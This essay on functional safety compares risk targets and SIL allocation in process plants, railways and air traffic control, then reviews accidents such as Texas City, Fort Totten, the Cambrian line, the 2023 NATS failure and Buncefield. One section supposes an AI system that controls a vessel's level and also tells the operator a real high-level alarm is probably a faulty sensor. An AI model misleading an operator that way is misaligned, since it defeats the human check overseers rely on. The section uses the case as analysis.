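Suppose a shutdown valve sticks open, unnoticed, at a rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or once in 114 years, and technicians test it every T hours. On average, a valve that sticks does so halfway between two tests, so the chance of finding it stuck at a random moment is about λT/2. With a yearly test, that is 0.0044, in the SIL 2 band. If the same valve is tested every ten years, it is 0.044, in the SIL 1 band.

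If the plant needs the valve every day, a stuck valve causes a hazard within a day, long before the next test. The hazard rate is then λ, and yearly testing makes almost no difference. For this reason, IEC's online dictionary entry *mode of operation (SIL)* also requires, for the low-demand case, that demands come no more than twice as often as proof tests. If a controller upsets the plant often enough to break these limits, the shutdown function moves into the high-demand column and its old reliability figure no longer applies.

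### Plants: from guide words to a shutdown function

Process engineers first look for ways the plant could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, a team of designers, operators and maintenance staff goes through the drawings one vessel or pipe at a time. They state what each part should do and then apply a fixed set of guide words to it. Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists the words as no, more, less, as well as, in part, reverse and other than, with early, late, before and after for timing. "More" applied to the level in a vessel means the vessel overfills. The team asks what could cause that, what would follow and what safeguards are already in place.

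The study produces scenarios without numbers, so engineers carry out a layer of protection analysis for the serious ones. They estimate how often each initiating event happens, multiply by the probability that each existing safeguard fails, and compare the result with the target. Any remaining gap determines how reliable the safety instrumented system must be. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, contains the rules for that system.

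A worked example shows how this goes. A closed vessel holds liquid with gas above it. If the level control fails, liquid keeps entering and compresses the gas until the vessel bursts. The estimates are:

- the level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year
- the operator fails to respond correctly to the high-level alarm 1 time in 10
- the relief valve, which should vent the vessel, fails 1 time in 100

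With those safeguards the vessel bursts 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 10,000 years. The company's target is 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, or once in two million years. Dividing the target by the estimate gives 5 × 10⁻³, so the shutdown function may fail on at most 1 demand in 200, which falls in the SIL 2 band.

Each of these inputs has a stated basis. HSE's laboratory (HSL, 2016) gives the IEC 61511 limit for an ordinary control system as an initiating event as 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or 0.088 a year, which engineers round to 0.1. If a company claims a lower rate, HSE treats the control system as safety-related, and the company has to develop it accordingly. HSE also takes 1 in 10 as the typical probability of operator error in a well-designed system, and 1 in 100 as the best achievable with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The target comes from the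 matrix in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, where a frequency between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ a year is broadly acceptable for an accident that kills up to ten people. For an accident that kills 11 to 50, the same frequency is tolerable only if the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

A SIL 2 rating also does not guarantee the required 5 × 10⁻³. The band runs up to 10⁻², so a certified SIL 2 function that fails 9 times in 1,000 demands would miss the target by nearly a factor of two. The example covers only one initiating event, but the target applies to all of them combined. If a blocked outlet pipe overfilled the vessel as often as a control failure does, the shutdown function's allowed probability of failure would halve.

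The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Under the fuel storage guidance, a safeguard therefore counts as a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer detects the danger, determines what to do and acts in time, so a high-level sensor with nobody to respond to it does not qualify. An independent layer shares no sensor, valve or person with the initiating event or another layer. A layer stays auditable only if the company keeps testing it, including the people in it.

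### One AI system in two roles

Suppose the company now installs a single AI system that controls the level and also advises the operator by ranking alarms and recommending responses. One day it underestimates the level, lets in more liquid, and tells the operator that the high-level alarm is probably due to a faulty sensor.

The alarm response is no longer independent of the failure that made it necessary, so it gets no credit in the calculation. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ bursts a year, and the shutdown function needs a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 failure in 2,000 demands, which is SIL 3. The requirement on this last safeguard is now ten times stricter, although no part of the plant has itself become less reliable. Technicians would have to proof-test the same valve and sensors about every five weeks instead of every year. That would meet only the numerical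 target, because SIL 3 also requires more fault-tolerant hardware and more rigorous development.

An alert operator would sometimes overrule the advice, so giving the operator no credit may seem harsh. If q is the chance that the operator fails when the AI system has failed, the shutdown function needs a probability of failure on demand of 5 × 10⁻⁴ / q. At q = 0.1, that is the original SIL 2 requirement. At q = 0.5, where the operator catches half of the AI system's errors, it is 10⁻³, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The company would need evidence for q, and a few simulator demonstrations with staff who expect a fault would be weak evidence.

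The fuel storage guidance takes a similar position on much simpler software, programs that track tank movements or warn of a stuck gauge. It does not let companies count these programs as protection layers, because they usually rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer. It also warns analysts to look for operators who have come to depend on these programs to know when to act.

A company can regain the credit by wiring a separate level switch to a separate alarm panel that the AI system cannot filter or explain away. HSE wants any alarm with a safety claim to be independent of the process control system, to stay on view while it is active and to have a simple, fixed written response. The company can then normally claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm response credited with more than that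 counts as a safety instrumented system, and the operator is part of it.

This mistake also happens in plants that use no AI. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a unit that recovers petrol vapour at a fuel terminal. Its overfill protection ran through the ordinary control system. When that system failed, it held the inlet and outlet valves open, and the weight of liquid in the storage tank pushed petrol through the unit and out of the air stack. The high-temperature protection and the emergency shutdown depended on the same control system. An analysis that credited each of these three functions with a tenfold risk reduction would have overstated their combined effect by a factor of 1,000. When HSE's laboratory reviewed the analyses that fuel companies submitted after Buncefield, it found doubtful sources of data and inconsistencies in how the analyses treated links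 between initiating events and protection layers.

### Railways: tolerable hazard rates

Railway signalling engineers begin with a hazard, such as a failure to detect a train, and set a tolerable hazard rate, the highest hourly rate at which it may occur. They then divide that rate among the equipment that could cause the hazard. In the European EN 50126 family of standards, EN 50126 covers the overall process, EN 50129 covers electronic signalling equipment, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software.

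Acmena, an Australian consultancy, works through a typical case. The tolerable rate for failing to detect a train is 5 × 10⁻⁸ an hour across the signalling system, or once in about 2,300 years. Any of 70 units can cause the hazard (eight interlocking units, 60 axle counters, a power supply and a communication system). Dividing the rate equally gives each unit a limit of 7.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, or once in about 160,000 years.

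In the plant, several safeguards must all fail before anyone is hurt, so engineers multiply small probabilities and the result shrinks quickly. In the signalling example, though, any one unit can cause the hazard alone, so the rates add up, and each new unit tightens the requirement on the others. Acmena's equal split even requires a rate below 10⁻⁹, the lowest that HSE says anyone can claim under IEC 61508. An interlocking typically has to meet SIL 4 for this reason.

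The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1136* (2015) also sets legal figures. It amended the common safety method, the procedure for judging changes to European railways. If the failure of a function could lead directly, without any further failure, to an accident with many people affected and several deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less. If the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one, the figure is 10⁻⁷. Where another barrier stands between the failure and the accident, the company may use a less strict figure if it can show the same level of safety.

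These figures apply to electronic functions, not to purely mechanical ones, and the regulation rules them out as targets for a country's whole railway. A company needs them only if it estimates the risk explicitly. It may instead follow an accepted code of practice or compare its system with a similar one already in use. The regulation also requires estimates to be robust, so that minor changes in the assumptions do not significantly change the requirements. The estimate in the plant example would have difficulty meeting this condition, because one judgement about how far an operator trusts a screen changes the result by a whole SIL. The EU's railway agency began preparing a review of its common safety methods in 2025, according to *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review* (Michiels and Spanhoff, 2025).

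### Air traffic: target levels of safety

Air traffic planners use a target level of safety, the highest accident rate per flight hour that the system may contribute. The best-known target applies to the 1,000-foot vertical spacing between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft used to fly 2,000 feet apart. The International Civil Aviation Organization accepted at most 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of that spacing, or one in 200 million flight hours. Half of this, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, covers technical errors in measuring and holding altitude. The other half covers all other causes, including controllers clearing aircraft to the wrong level and pilots mishearing instructions.

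Collisions at such a rate are too rare to count, so analysts calculate the rate instead. They measure how far real aircraft stray from their assigned heights, estimate how often two aircraft pass one above the other, and work out how often both would also be at the same height. Most of the inputs come from ordinary traffic, which gives the estimate a firmer basis than the 1-in-10 assumption about a plant operator. The estimate is weakest for large errors, because they are rare and the data on them depend on someone reporting them.

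A flight hour is also a different unit from an operating hour. A centre handling 200 aircraft accumulates 200 flight hours every hour, so a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour allows it 10⁻⁶ accidents per hour of operation. The raw numbers in the table are a poor guide to which sector is safest.

| | Petrochemical plants | Railways | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the target counts** | Accidents of a given severity in one scenario | Dangerous failures of one function | Fatal accidents after loss of separation |
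| **Unit** | Per year | Per operating hour | Per flight hour |
| **Example** | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ for direct, catastrophic failures | 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 1,000-foot spacing |
| **How engineers share it out** | Multiply the failure probabilities of independent safeguards | Add the rates of components that can each cause the hazard | Divide it between technical and operational errors |
| **Grades for software** | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Assurance levels AL6 to AL1 |

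Software for ground systems has its own standard, which the European body EUROCAE publishes as ED-109A and its American counterpart RTCA as DO-278A. Engineers pick one of six assurance levels according to the worst outcome the software could contribute to, with AL1 the strictest. The level determines which checks they carry out and how many need independent reviewers. They must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that exercise it, and at AL1 they must also show that every condition in every decision affects the result. No assurance level carries a failure rate. Completing all the work for AL1 does not show that the software fails less than once in a given number of hours, and the standard does not allow developers to claim that it does.

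### The limit of testing

The reluctance to give software a number follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

If a system runs for T hours without failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate λ is the rate that would give such a run a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T. A failure-free run of 3,000 hours therefore supports a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours, but not a lower rate.

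To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ an hour, a test without failures must last about 3 × 10⁹ hours, or 342,000 years. A thousand trains running day and night would need 342 years. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/T to about 4.7/T, where T is the length of the test in hours, and the test must last more than 50% longer.

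The same reasoning covers failures on demand. With no failures in n independent trials, the bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. The plant's shutdown function would need 600 demands without a failure at SIL 2, and 6,000 after the AI system removed the operator's credit. For a train's obstacle detector, suppose a train meets a person on the track once every 1,000 hours and every missed detection is fatal. To stay within the European figure of 10⁻⁷ an hour for such accidents, the detector may miss at most 1 person in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would take 30,000 encounters without a miss.

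The bound behind that last figure assumes that the trials resemble service. Thirty thousand frames of one volunteer on a sunny test track amount to very few independent encounters. The bound also applies to one fixed version of the software, so strictly a developer who retrains the network has to start the trials again. Service hours have the same restrictions, and a fleet could build up enough of them only at the lower integrity levels. A hundred units need about three and a half years to support 10⁻⁶ an hour, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

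Statisticians can shorten the test by starting from a prior belief that the system is very reliable. Most of the confidence then comes from whatever justified that belief, so assurance again depends on how the developers built the system.

### Process, diversity and proof

In all three sectors, developers therefore justify the strictest claims mainly by their development process. They write down the requirements, design from them, review the code, test each part and have independent people check the results. IEC 61508 treats software faults differently from worn relays because relays fail at random, at a rate that can be measured, whereas software faults are systematic. They are present from the start and cause a failure whenever the inputs that trigger them occur. The European railway regulation likewise requires, separately from its hourly figures, that systematic faults be controlled through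 suitable safety and quality processes.

No one has derived a failure rate from a development process, so the link between SIL 4 methods and 10⁻⁹ an hour is a convention. The best evidence for it comes from aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software or equipment that failed to match its specification, even though developers rely mostly on code reviews, static analysis (automatic checking of code without running it) and testing. They attribute the failures to wrong or incomplete requirements, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. This evidence supports careful development, but it also indicates that the remaining danger lies in the specification, and it concerns equipment on board rather than air traffic centres.

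Another approach is design diversity, in which separate teams build two versions and comparing their outputs catches errors in either one. Suppose each version fails on 1 demand in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both versions fail together on 1 demand in a million. If a tenth of each version's failures are shared, they fail together on about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity improves reliability, but they consider it very difficult to say by how much, so diversity improves safety more than it increases confidence that the system is safe.

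Mathematical proof can cover all inputs at once. The developers of the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, used a formal method to prove that safety-critical code met its specification. Interlocking suits this approach because engineers can state its rules exactly. For example, two conflicting routes must never be set at the same time, and points must never be movable under a train. But code proved to follow these rules will also follow any mistake in them, so a proof would not have stopped the Radio Block Centre in the earlier example from sending one train towards another.

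### Learned components without a specification

Each of these methods relies on a written specification. Developers trace code to it, diverse teams build from it and proofs refer to it. An obstacle detector has no complete specification, because nobody can write a rule for recognising a person from pixels. Its training images take the place of that rule, but they are only examples. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers are left with random testing, deliberate attempts to provoke failures and robustness checks, all of which treat the network as a black box and give very low confidence. They recommend runtime supervision or a diverse second system to compensate.

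Standards committees came to a similar position earlier. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, report that IEC 61508 marks AI as not recommended from SIL 2 upwards because it can make software less predictable and harder to understand and verify. They describe this as practically a ban, which is a little strong, since the entry concerns AI used for correcting faults and developers can still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify it. However, the reasons for the marking apply at least as well to a neural network that looks for people. Acmena notes the same marking in EN 50716, the railway software standard.

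Two rules can make a learned component difficult to justify on a European railway. If a detector overlooks people whenever the sun is low, that meets the regulation's definition of a systematic failure. An hourly failure rate is therefore not enough to justify the detector, and the company has to show that it controls such failures through recognised development processes. However, the recognised standard for railway software does not recommend AI.

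A limit of 10⁻⁷ an hour is as sensible for a learned detector as for a relay, because a fatal error does the same harm whichever device makes it. It is therefore hard to see why Acmena concludes that AI needs new safety targets. The sectors do lack an accepted way to show that a learned component meets the target.

The main international document on the subject is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that describes options but contains no requirements. IET's *Six Honest Serving Men of AI Functional Safety* quotes the three uses of AI that the report covers. Developers may put AI inside a safety function, as with the obstacle detector, use conventional safety functions to protect equipment that AI controls, as with a shutdown system on a column under a learned controller, or use AI to design safety functions. Acmena gives a mild example of the last use, in which scripts and AI collected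 the assumptions from thousands of pages of design documents.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop the first under current functional safety standards, and the second with additional methods that they can identify. No adequate set of methods is known for the third. A deep network for detecting people does not belong in the first class, and its developer would have to argue that it belongs in the second. ISO and IEC have been working on a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn this description into requirements. It was still in draft in 2025.

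Russell Bee, an engineer quoted in the IET article, points to systems that operate alongside safety functions without being part of them, such as an AI agent that approves permits to work on safety-critical equipment. The operator's adviser in the plant example is another. If the company claims credit for the alarm response, the adviser is part of a safety function and the company has to assure it as one. If the company claims no credit, the adviser is an ordinary operating aid and the shutdown system has to reach SIL 3. If the company claimed the credit but treated the adviser as an aid, its calculation would require only SIL 2 for the shutdown system, and the vessel would burst ten times as often as calculated.

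## Accidents in which the control system acted on false information

The calculations in the previous section start from a list of things that can go wrong. The four events below began with something that engineers had left off the list, or had listed but failed to guard against. In each, automatic equipment acted on false information that looked valid, and investigators traced that information from its source to the people who relied on it.

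### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation column 52 metres tall. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in while none came out. A level transmitter in the base should have revealed the problem, but it covered only about the bottom three metres. It sensed the buoyancy of a cylinder hanging in the liquid. Once the cylinder was submerged, adding liquid did not change its buoyancy, but heating the liquid made it less dense and reduced the buoyancy. As the column warmed up, the control room display therefore showed a level of under three metres, slowly dropping, while the real level climbed towards the top. HSE's warning about gauges that depend on density applies here too, and this transmitter was out of calibration.

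Liquid ran over the top into a pipe meant for vapour, and its weight forced open the relief valves lower down. These emptied into a drum with a stack open to the air, causing a release from the stack that the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB, 2025) compares to a geyser. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the CSB's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Everyone who died was in or near work trailers, some of them only 37 metres from the drum.

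A separate high-level alarm should have caught the error, but it did not sound. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB cites six safety issues in BP refinery explosion* (2005) reports that the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were already malfunctioning before startup, and that investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board concluded BP should not have started the column in that state.

The operators could also have worked out the level by subtracting the liquid that had left the column from the liquid that had entered it, but their screens did not make the imbalance between the two flows obvious. The board recommended that BP fit such columns with several level indicators and automatic protection against overfilling, and redesign the displays to show the balance of material going in and out.

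### Fort Totten, 2009

Washington's metro used audio-frequency track circuits. In each section, a transmitter at one end sent a signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end, which kept a relay energized as long as the signal arrived. The automatic system used the relays to determine which sections were occupied, and it sent permitted speeds only to sections that registered as occupied. A train that received no speed command defaulted to a limit of zero and braked.

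On 17 June 2009, a crew replaced a part that connects one of these circuits to the rails, and raised the transmitter's power from 30 to 55 per cent, well within its specification, to make the circuit work with the new part. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), transistors in the transmitter produced an unwanted oscillation at this setting, which leaked through the metal equipment rack into the receiver and imitated the signal from the rails. As a result, the relay stayed up while a train stood on the section. The effect was erratic. In the investigators' tests, the circuit failed to detect trains at 55 per cent power but detected them at 30 and 60.

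For five days the track circuit missed almost every train, and nobody noticed the fault. Each missed train lost its speed command and began to brake, but its momentum carried it into the next section, which detected it and sent a new command. Drivers did not report these interruptions because brief losses of speed commands were common in normal operation.

On the afternoon of 22 June, a driver operating his train manually entered the section at about 25 mph, behind another train. When his speed command disappeared, the train stopped with its whole length inside the 225-metre section. The train behind it, which was running automatically, had also stopped, correctly, because the system could still detect the manually driven train. After 39 seconds the system sent the automatic train a command for 55 mph. Its driver could not see the stationary train around a curve. She applied the emergency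 brake when it came into view, but the trains collided with the system still commanding 55 mph. She and eight other people died, and ambulances took 52 to hospital.

The default to zero speed, a standard fail-safe measure, contributed to the collision by stopping a train in the one place where the equipment could not detect it. A stopped train is safe only as long as the trains behind it also stop.

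Controllers had little chance of intervening. The control centre's software issued about 8,000 alarms a week for faulty track circuits and cleared each one after a minute if nobody responded. Faulty circuits also put more than 1,000 non-existent trains a week on the screens. To remove these, the software deleted any train whose sections had all registered as vacant for 30 seconds, and it raised no alarm when it did so. It could not distinguish a non-existent train from a real one that the track circuits had stopped detecting.

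The calculation of permitted speeds had a similar gap. It used only the current state of each section, although a train that has entered a section and not left must still be there. After the collision, the NTSB urged the transit authority to check the occupancy data in real time for trains that disappear from it.

The authority had received a warning four years earlier, in 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stationary trains and two drivers in succession had to brake by hand. They estimated that they stopped 50 feet and 20 feet short of the train ahead. The authority's engineers suspected an electrical fault between two cables. They replaced every component of the circuit and wrote software to search past data for trains that had disappeared too soon. They also required technicians to test circuits by placing a wire across the rails in the middle of a section as well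 as near the end.

That test would have exposed the fault at Fort Totten on 17 June, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed had heard of the enhanced procedure. One engineer had kept the old Rosslyn modules in his office. His test equipment could not measure frequencies high enough to reveal an oscillation, but investigators found one when they tested the modules in 2009. Stored data showed that the Rosslyn circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least 1988.

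The authority also had a formal safety analysis, a fault tree that consultants drew up in 1980. It diagrammed the combinations of failures that could lead to a collision, but left out failures of the train control equipment. The NTSB recommended a new analysis covering every foreseeable way the system could fail to detect a train, and the permanent removal of that generation of circuit modules.

### The Cambrian line, 2017

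On the morning of 20 October 2017, a driver on the Cambrian line in Wales told his signaller that the speed limit on his cab display did not reflect temporary speed restrictions, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018). The line had used a pilot installation of in-cab signalling since 2011. After the driver's call, control centre staff found that the fault affected other trains, according to Modern Railways' *Cambrian ETCS failure to be investigated*.

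Four trains had run without the temporary speed restrictions, though nobody was hurt. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) records that one approached a level crossing at 80 km/h, where the temporary limit was 30 km/h to give people enough warning to cross. Someone who first sees a train 250 metres away has 30 seconds to cross if it is travelling at 30 km/h, and 11 seconds at 80 km/h.

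The previous evening, the signalling computer had restarted automatically without loading the restrictions, but a screen in the control centre showed them as loaded. The standards required an independent check of the upload. RAIB found that the system's designer had expected signallers to make this check by looking at that screen, so even a careful check would have missed the fault.

The fault was dangerous because the computer on the Cambrian line needed data to slow trains down, and losing the data let them go faster. A track circuit, by contrast, stops trains when it loses its current. An empty list of restrictions is also a valid message, because on some days there are none. A safer design would not issue movement authorities after a restart until a second computer had confirmed that the list was complete.

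RAIB made five recommendations, including a process in which the client sets out the safety justifications it expects from each supplier and makes sure the safety evidence stays traceable throughout the project. The remedies took years, with the rail regulator recording one recommendation as implemented by December 2020 and closing the last two in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024). Simon French, RAIB's chief inspector at the time, called much of the experience with the pilot positive but considered some of the incidents potentially dangerous.

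### UK air traffic control, 2023

The fourth event was not an accident, and it began with a correct flight plan. NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control in the UK, uses a computer to work out which part of each flight's route lies in UK airspace. On 28 August 2023 the computer received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel that the Civil Aviation Authority commissioned, reconstructs what happened next.

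Eurocontrol, the European agency that distributes flight plans, had added waypoints to the route, as it normally does. The NATS software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added, because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain that code, but it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass hours before it reached Britain.

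The software had therefore calculated a route that left the UK before entering it. It classed this as impossible and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup computer took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

Restarting the computers did not help. The system that fed them removed a plan from its queue only after one of them had finished processing it, so on every reconnection it sent the same plan and caused the same shutdown. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS did not contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for more than four hours. The manufacturer estimates that it then took no more than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to remove the plan from the queue.

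NATS had foreseen the problem with duplicate waypoints, and its design document required the software to handle them. Frequentis Comsoft missed this logic during coding, and neither company found the omission in testing. Both told the panel that they could not reasonably have found it beforehand, because the system had processed over 15 million plans without encountering this combination. The panel disagreed enough to recommend a review of NATS's software assurance.

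The panel had good grounds for this. By the rule in the previous section, a run without failures supports a claim of at most three failures in a run of that length. Fifteen million plans over about five years therefore support a claim of at most one failure in 5 million plans, or about one every 20 months, so the record was consistent with a fault that would shut the system down again within two years.

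### Safeguards that shared the fault

| | Check or backup | Why it did not help | Evidence that contradicted the false information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texas City** | A separate high-level alarm | It was already faulty, like the indicator it backed up | Hours of liquid going in and none coming out |
| **Fort Totten** | Control centre display | It took its information from the same track circuit | A train had entered the section and not left it |
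| **Cambrian line** | Signallers checking a screen | The screen wrongly showed the restrictions as loaded | Restrictions in force the day before had vanished without anyone lifting them |
| **UK flight planning** | A second computer | It ran the same software on the same plan | The aircraft would pass Devil's Lake long before reaching the UK |

These events partly support Leveson's view that accidents can happen while every part works as designed. The UK failure is the closest match, since the software, the queue and the backup all worked as programmed, although the programming lacked a check that NATS had asked for. Texas City is a poor match because several instruments were broken. All four share a narrower pattern, in which a component passed on a wrong value in the normal format, and the equipment and people that received it had no reason to treat it differently from a correct one.

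The Fort Totten collision also fits poorly with Perrow's classification, which puts railways among the systems with simple, visible interactions. A signal leaked through an equipment rack, and he expects that kind of unplanned link in chemical plants. One collision does not overturn the classification, since he allows for a few such links in any system, but it shows that old, simple-looking equipment can contain them.

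The two UK computers had separate power supplies and data feeds and stood in different rooms. NATS and the manufacturer said that having two was mainly meant to protect against hardware failure. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considers this too expensive for flight plans. The panel asked NATS to review that policy. It also thought the backup should never have received a plan that had just shut down the main computer, and the manufacturer agreed with hindsight. Withholding the plan would have cost far less than writing the software twice.

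### Stopping and carrying on

In the first three events, the pumps kept filling the column, the second train accelerated, and the Welsh trains ran at their usual speeds. The UK system instead stopped, and the panel found no reports of safety incidents caused directly by the failure.

Stopping worked because it affected the planning of flights, not the control of aircraft in the air. Controllers' workstations already held four hours of flight data, and staff used that time to keep the data accurate by hand. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, compared with up to 800 in a normal busy hour. Controllers would soon have been working from outdated information if traffic had continued as usual, so NATS and Eurocontrol restricted departures. They allowed 360 flights an hour through UK airspace from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. The restrictions could not hold back aircraft that were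 already flying or had departed from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Air traffic control therefore has something close to a safe state for aircraft still on the ground.

The panel estimated that the failure cost £75 million to £100 million in total. It affected over 700,000 people, of whom about 300,000 had their flights cancelled and 95,000 waited more than three hours, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*.

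NATS defended the shutdown on the grounds that the software could not tell whether one flight plan or many had gone wrong, so the safest course was to stop, sound an alarm and let an engineer investigate. The panel still thought the system should have isolated the plan. It also noted that the regulator had chosen not to audit upgrades to the system, partly because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. That judgement proved correct, but the panel wanted regulators to consider lost capacity too when they choose which systems to audit.

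Railways and petrochemical plants have little excuse for continuing to operate on false information, since a metro can stop its trains and a refinery can cut the feed to a column. Their control systems lacked a rule that compared the false information with something already known. The UK air traffic software had such a rule, which checked that a flight does not leave UK airspace before entering it. The check worked, but the designers made an expensive mistake in what they had the computers do next.

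### What this means for learned components

None of the four events involved a learned component, so the comparison with machine learning is an analogy. The Texas City transmitter is the closest parallel, because it gave a believable reading for a condition far outside its range. Many image-recognition networks do something similar. They score each category learned in training and scale the scores to add up to one. If an image is unlike anything in the training data, the network still divides the total among those categories and may give nearly all of it to one of them.

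Suppose an obstacle detector has never processed a picture of a person crouching under a reflective blanket, and it gives "clear track" a score of 0.98. The braking computer receives the same message as it would for an empty line. A high score is not evidence that the network has processed a similar scene before, so a separate component has to check for unfamiliar inputs. A second copy of the same network doesn't help because it would make the same mistake, just as the second NATS computer stopped at the same flight plan as the first.

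Learned components are also harder to repair. After Fort Totten, engineers wrote a test that detects the oscillation. After the UK failure, NATS listed the four conditions that a flight plan had to meet to cause the shutdown and filtered out plans that met them. The developers of a learned detector can add the missed image to the training data, but they cannot list every image that would cause the same mistake.

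The rules in the last column of the table carry over better because they do not depend on how the component works. For example, a person does not vanish between one frame and the next. If the detector finds someone between the rails in ten successive frames but not in the eleventh, an ordinary computer can keep the brakes on until the train's staff or a controller confirms that the track is clear. A similar rule could check the balance of liquid in and out of a distillation column run by a learned controller. Such rules do not help if the detector never finds the person.

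### The limits of case reports

An investigation report gives detailed evidence about one event, which can be enough to refute a claim that a design makes such an event impossible. The Fort Totten accident, for example, showed that a section of track can be occupied even when its track circuit reports it clear.

Case reports give little information about how common such faults are, but in this case the transit authority went on to test its other circuits for the oscillation. It found oscillation in the transmitters of 208 circuits, and in both the transmitter and receiver of 82. Only eight needed correction to bring the signal below the safe threshold, so most oscillating circuits were still detecting trains. The NTSB knew of no other metro with this type of oscillation.

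Investigators' accounts of causes can also be wrong or incomplete. The engineers at Rosslyn blamed a cable fault that they could never demonstrate. Two inquiries into the Texas City disaster emphasised different causes. Within two months BP had announced disciplinary action against supervisors and hourly staff, and it fired several employees, while its own team was still checking whether the level alarms had worked, according to EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*. The Chemical Safety Board later attributed the disaster to organisational and safety deficiencies at every level of the company. The board's account deserves more weight because the board was independent and had more time. But no investigator can repeat the events with better management or different operators to see whether the column would still overflow.

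Investigators also learn only of events that somebody reports. The engineers learned of the near-collisions at Rosslyn an hour and a half later, when one of them overheard a conversation about emergency braking. The faulty restart in Wales became known because a driver mentioned it to his signaller. Nobody knows how many similar faults went unnoticed, but the Rosslyn circuit had missed trains for more than 16 years before anyone investigated it.

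The successes of automation are even less visible, because investigators do not write reports about trains that stop correctly. Shortly before the collision at Fort Totten, the automatic system had correctly stopped the second train behind the first, as it had presumably done for other trains many times that day. To find out whether automation prevents more accidents than it causes, researchers need counts of ordinary journeys and operating hours as well as accidents, both for automated systems and for the human drivers and operators they replace.

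## Accidents in which protection was missing, ignored or contradictory

A separate safeguard can prevent false information from causing an accident if it stops the process in time. At a British fuel depot and on a Singapore metro line, that safeguard had stopped working without the staff knowing. Above Lake Constance, a controller and an onboard computer gave one crew opposite orders. At a Welsh refinery and near a Washington airport, warnings sounded, but people could not use them effectively in the time they had.

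### Buncefield, 2005

At 18:50 on 10 December 2005, petrol began arriving by pipeline in Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and could trigger three alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch, set above the highest alarm level, should have closed the pipeline valves automatically.

At the Buncefield fuel depot, the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 03:05 while the tank was filling. The screen showed a constant level, so the three alarms stayed silent. The switch meant to prevent overfilling did not work either, and at 05:37 petrol began to spill from vents in the roof. *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major hazard sites, reports that over 250,000 litres escaped and that a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across before it ignited, probably from a spark as the firewater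 pump started. The explosion injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, but it happened early on a Sunday morning, when the industrial estate next door was quiet.

To test the switch, a technician was meant to raise its lever to simulate a full tank, then return it to the horizontal and padlock it there. Lowering the lever disabled the switch. The lowered position existed only because the manufacturer also sold the switch for detecting low levels, and it had no use on Tank 912. The contractor that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay down or drop by itself after a test, and none of the depot's staff knew that this mattered.

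At Buncefield, each test of the shutdown switch could leave it disabled, although frequent testing should make such a device more reliable. The depot could have kept a complete record of successful tests even if the switch did not work between them.

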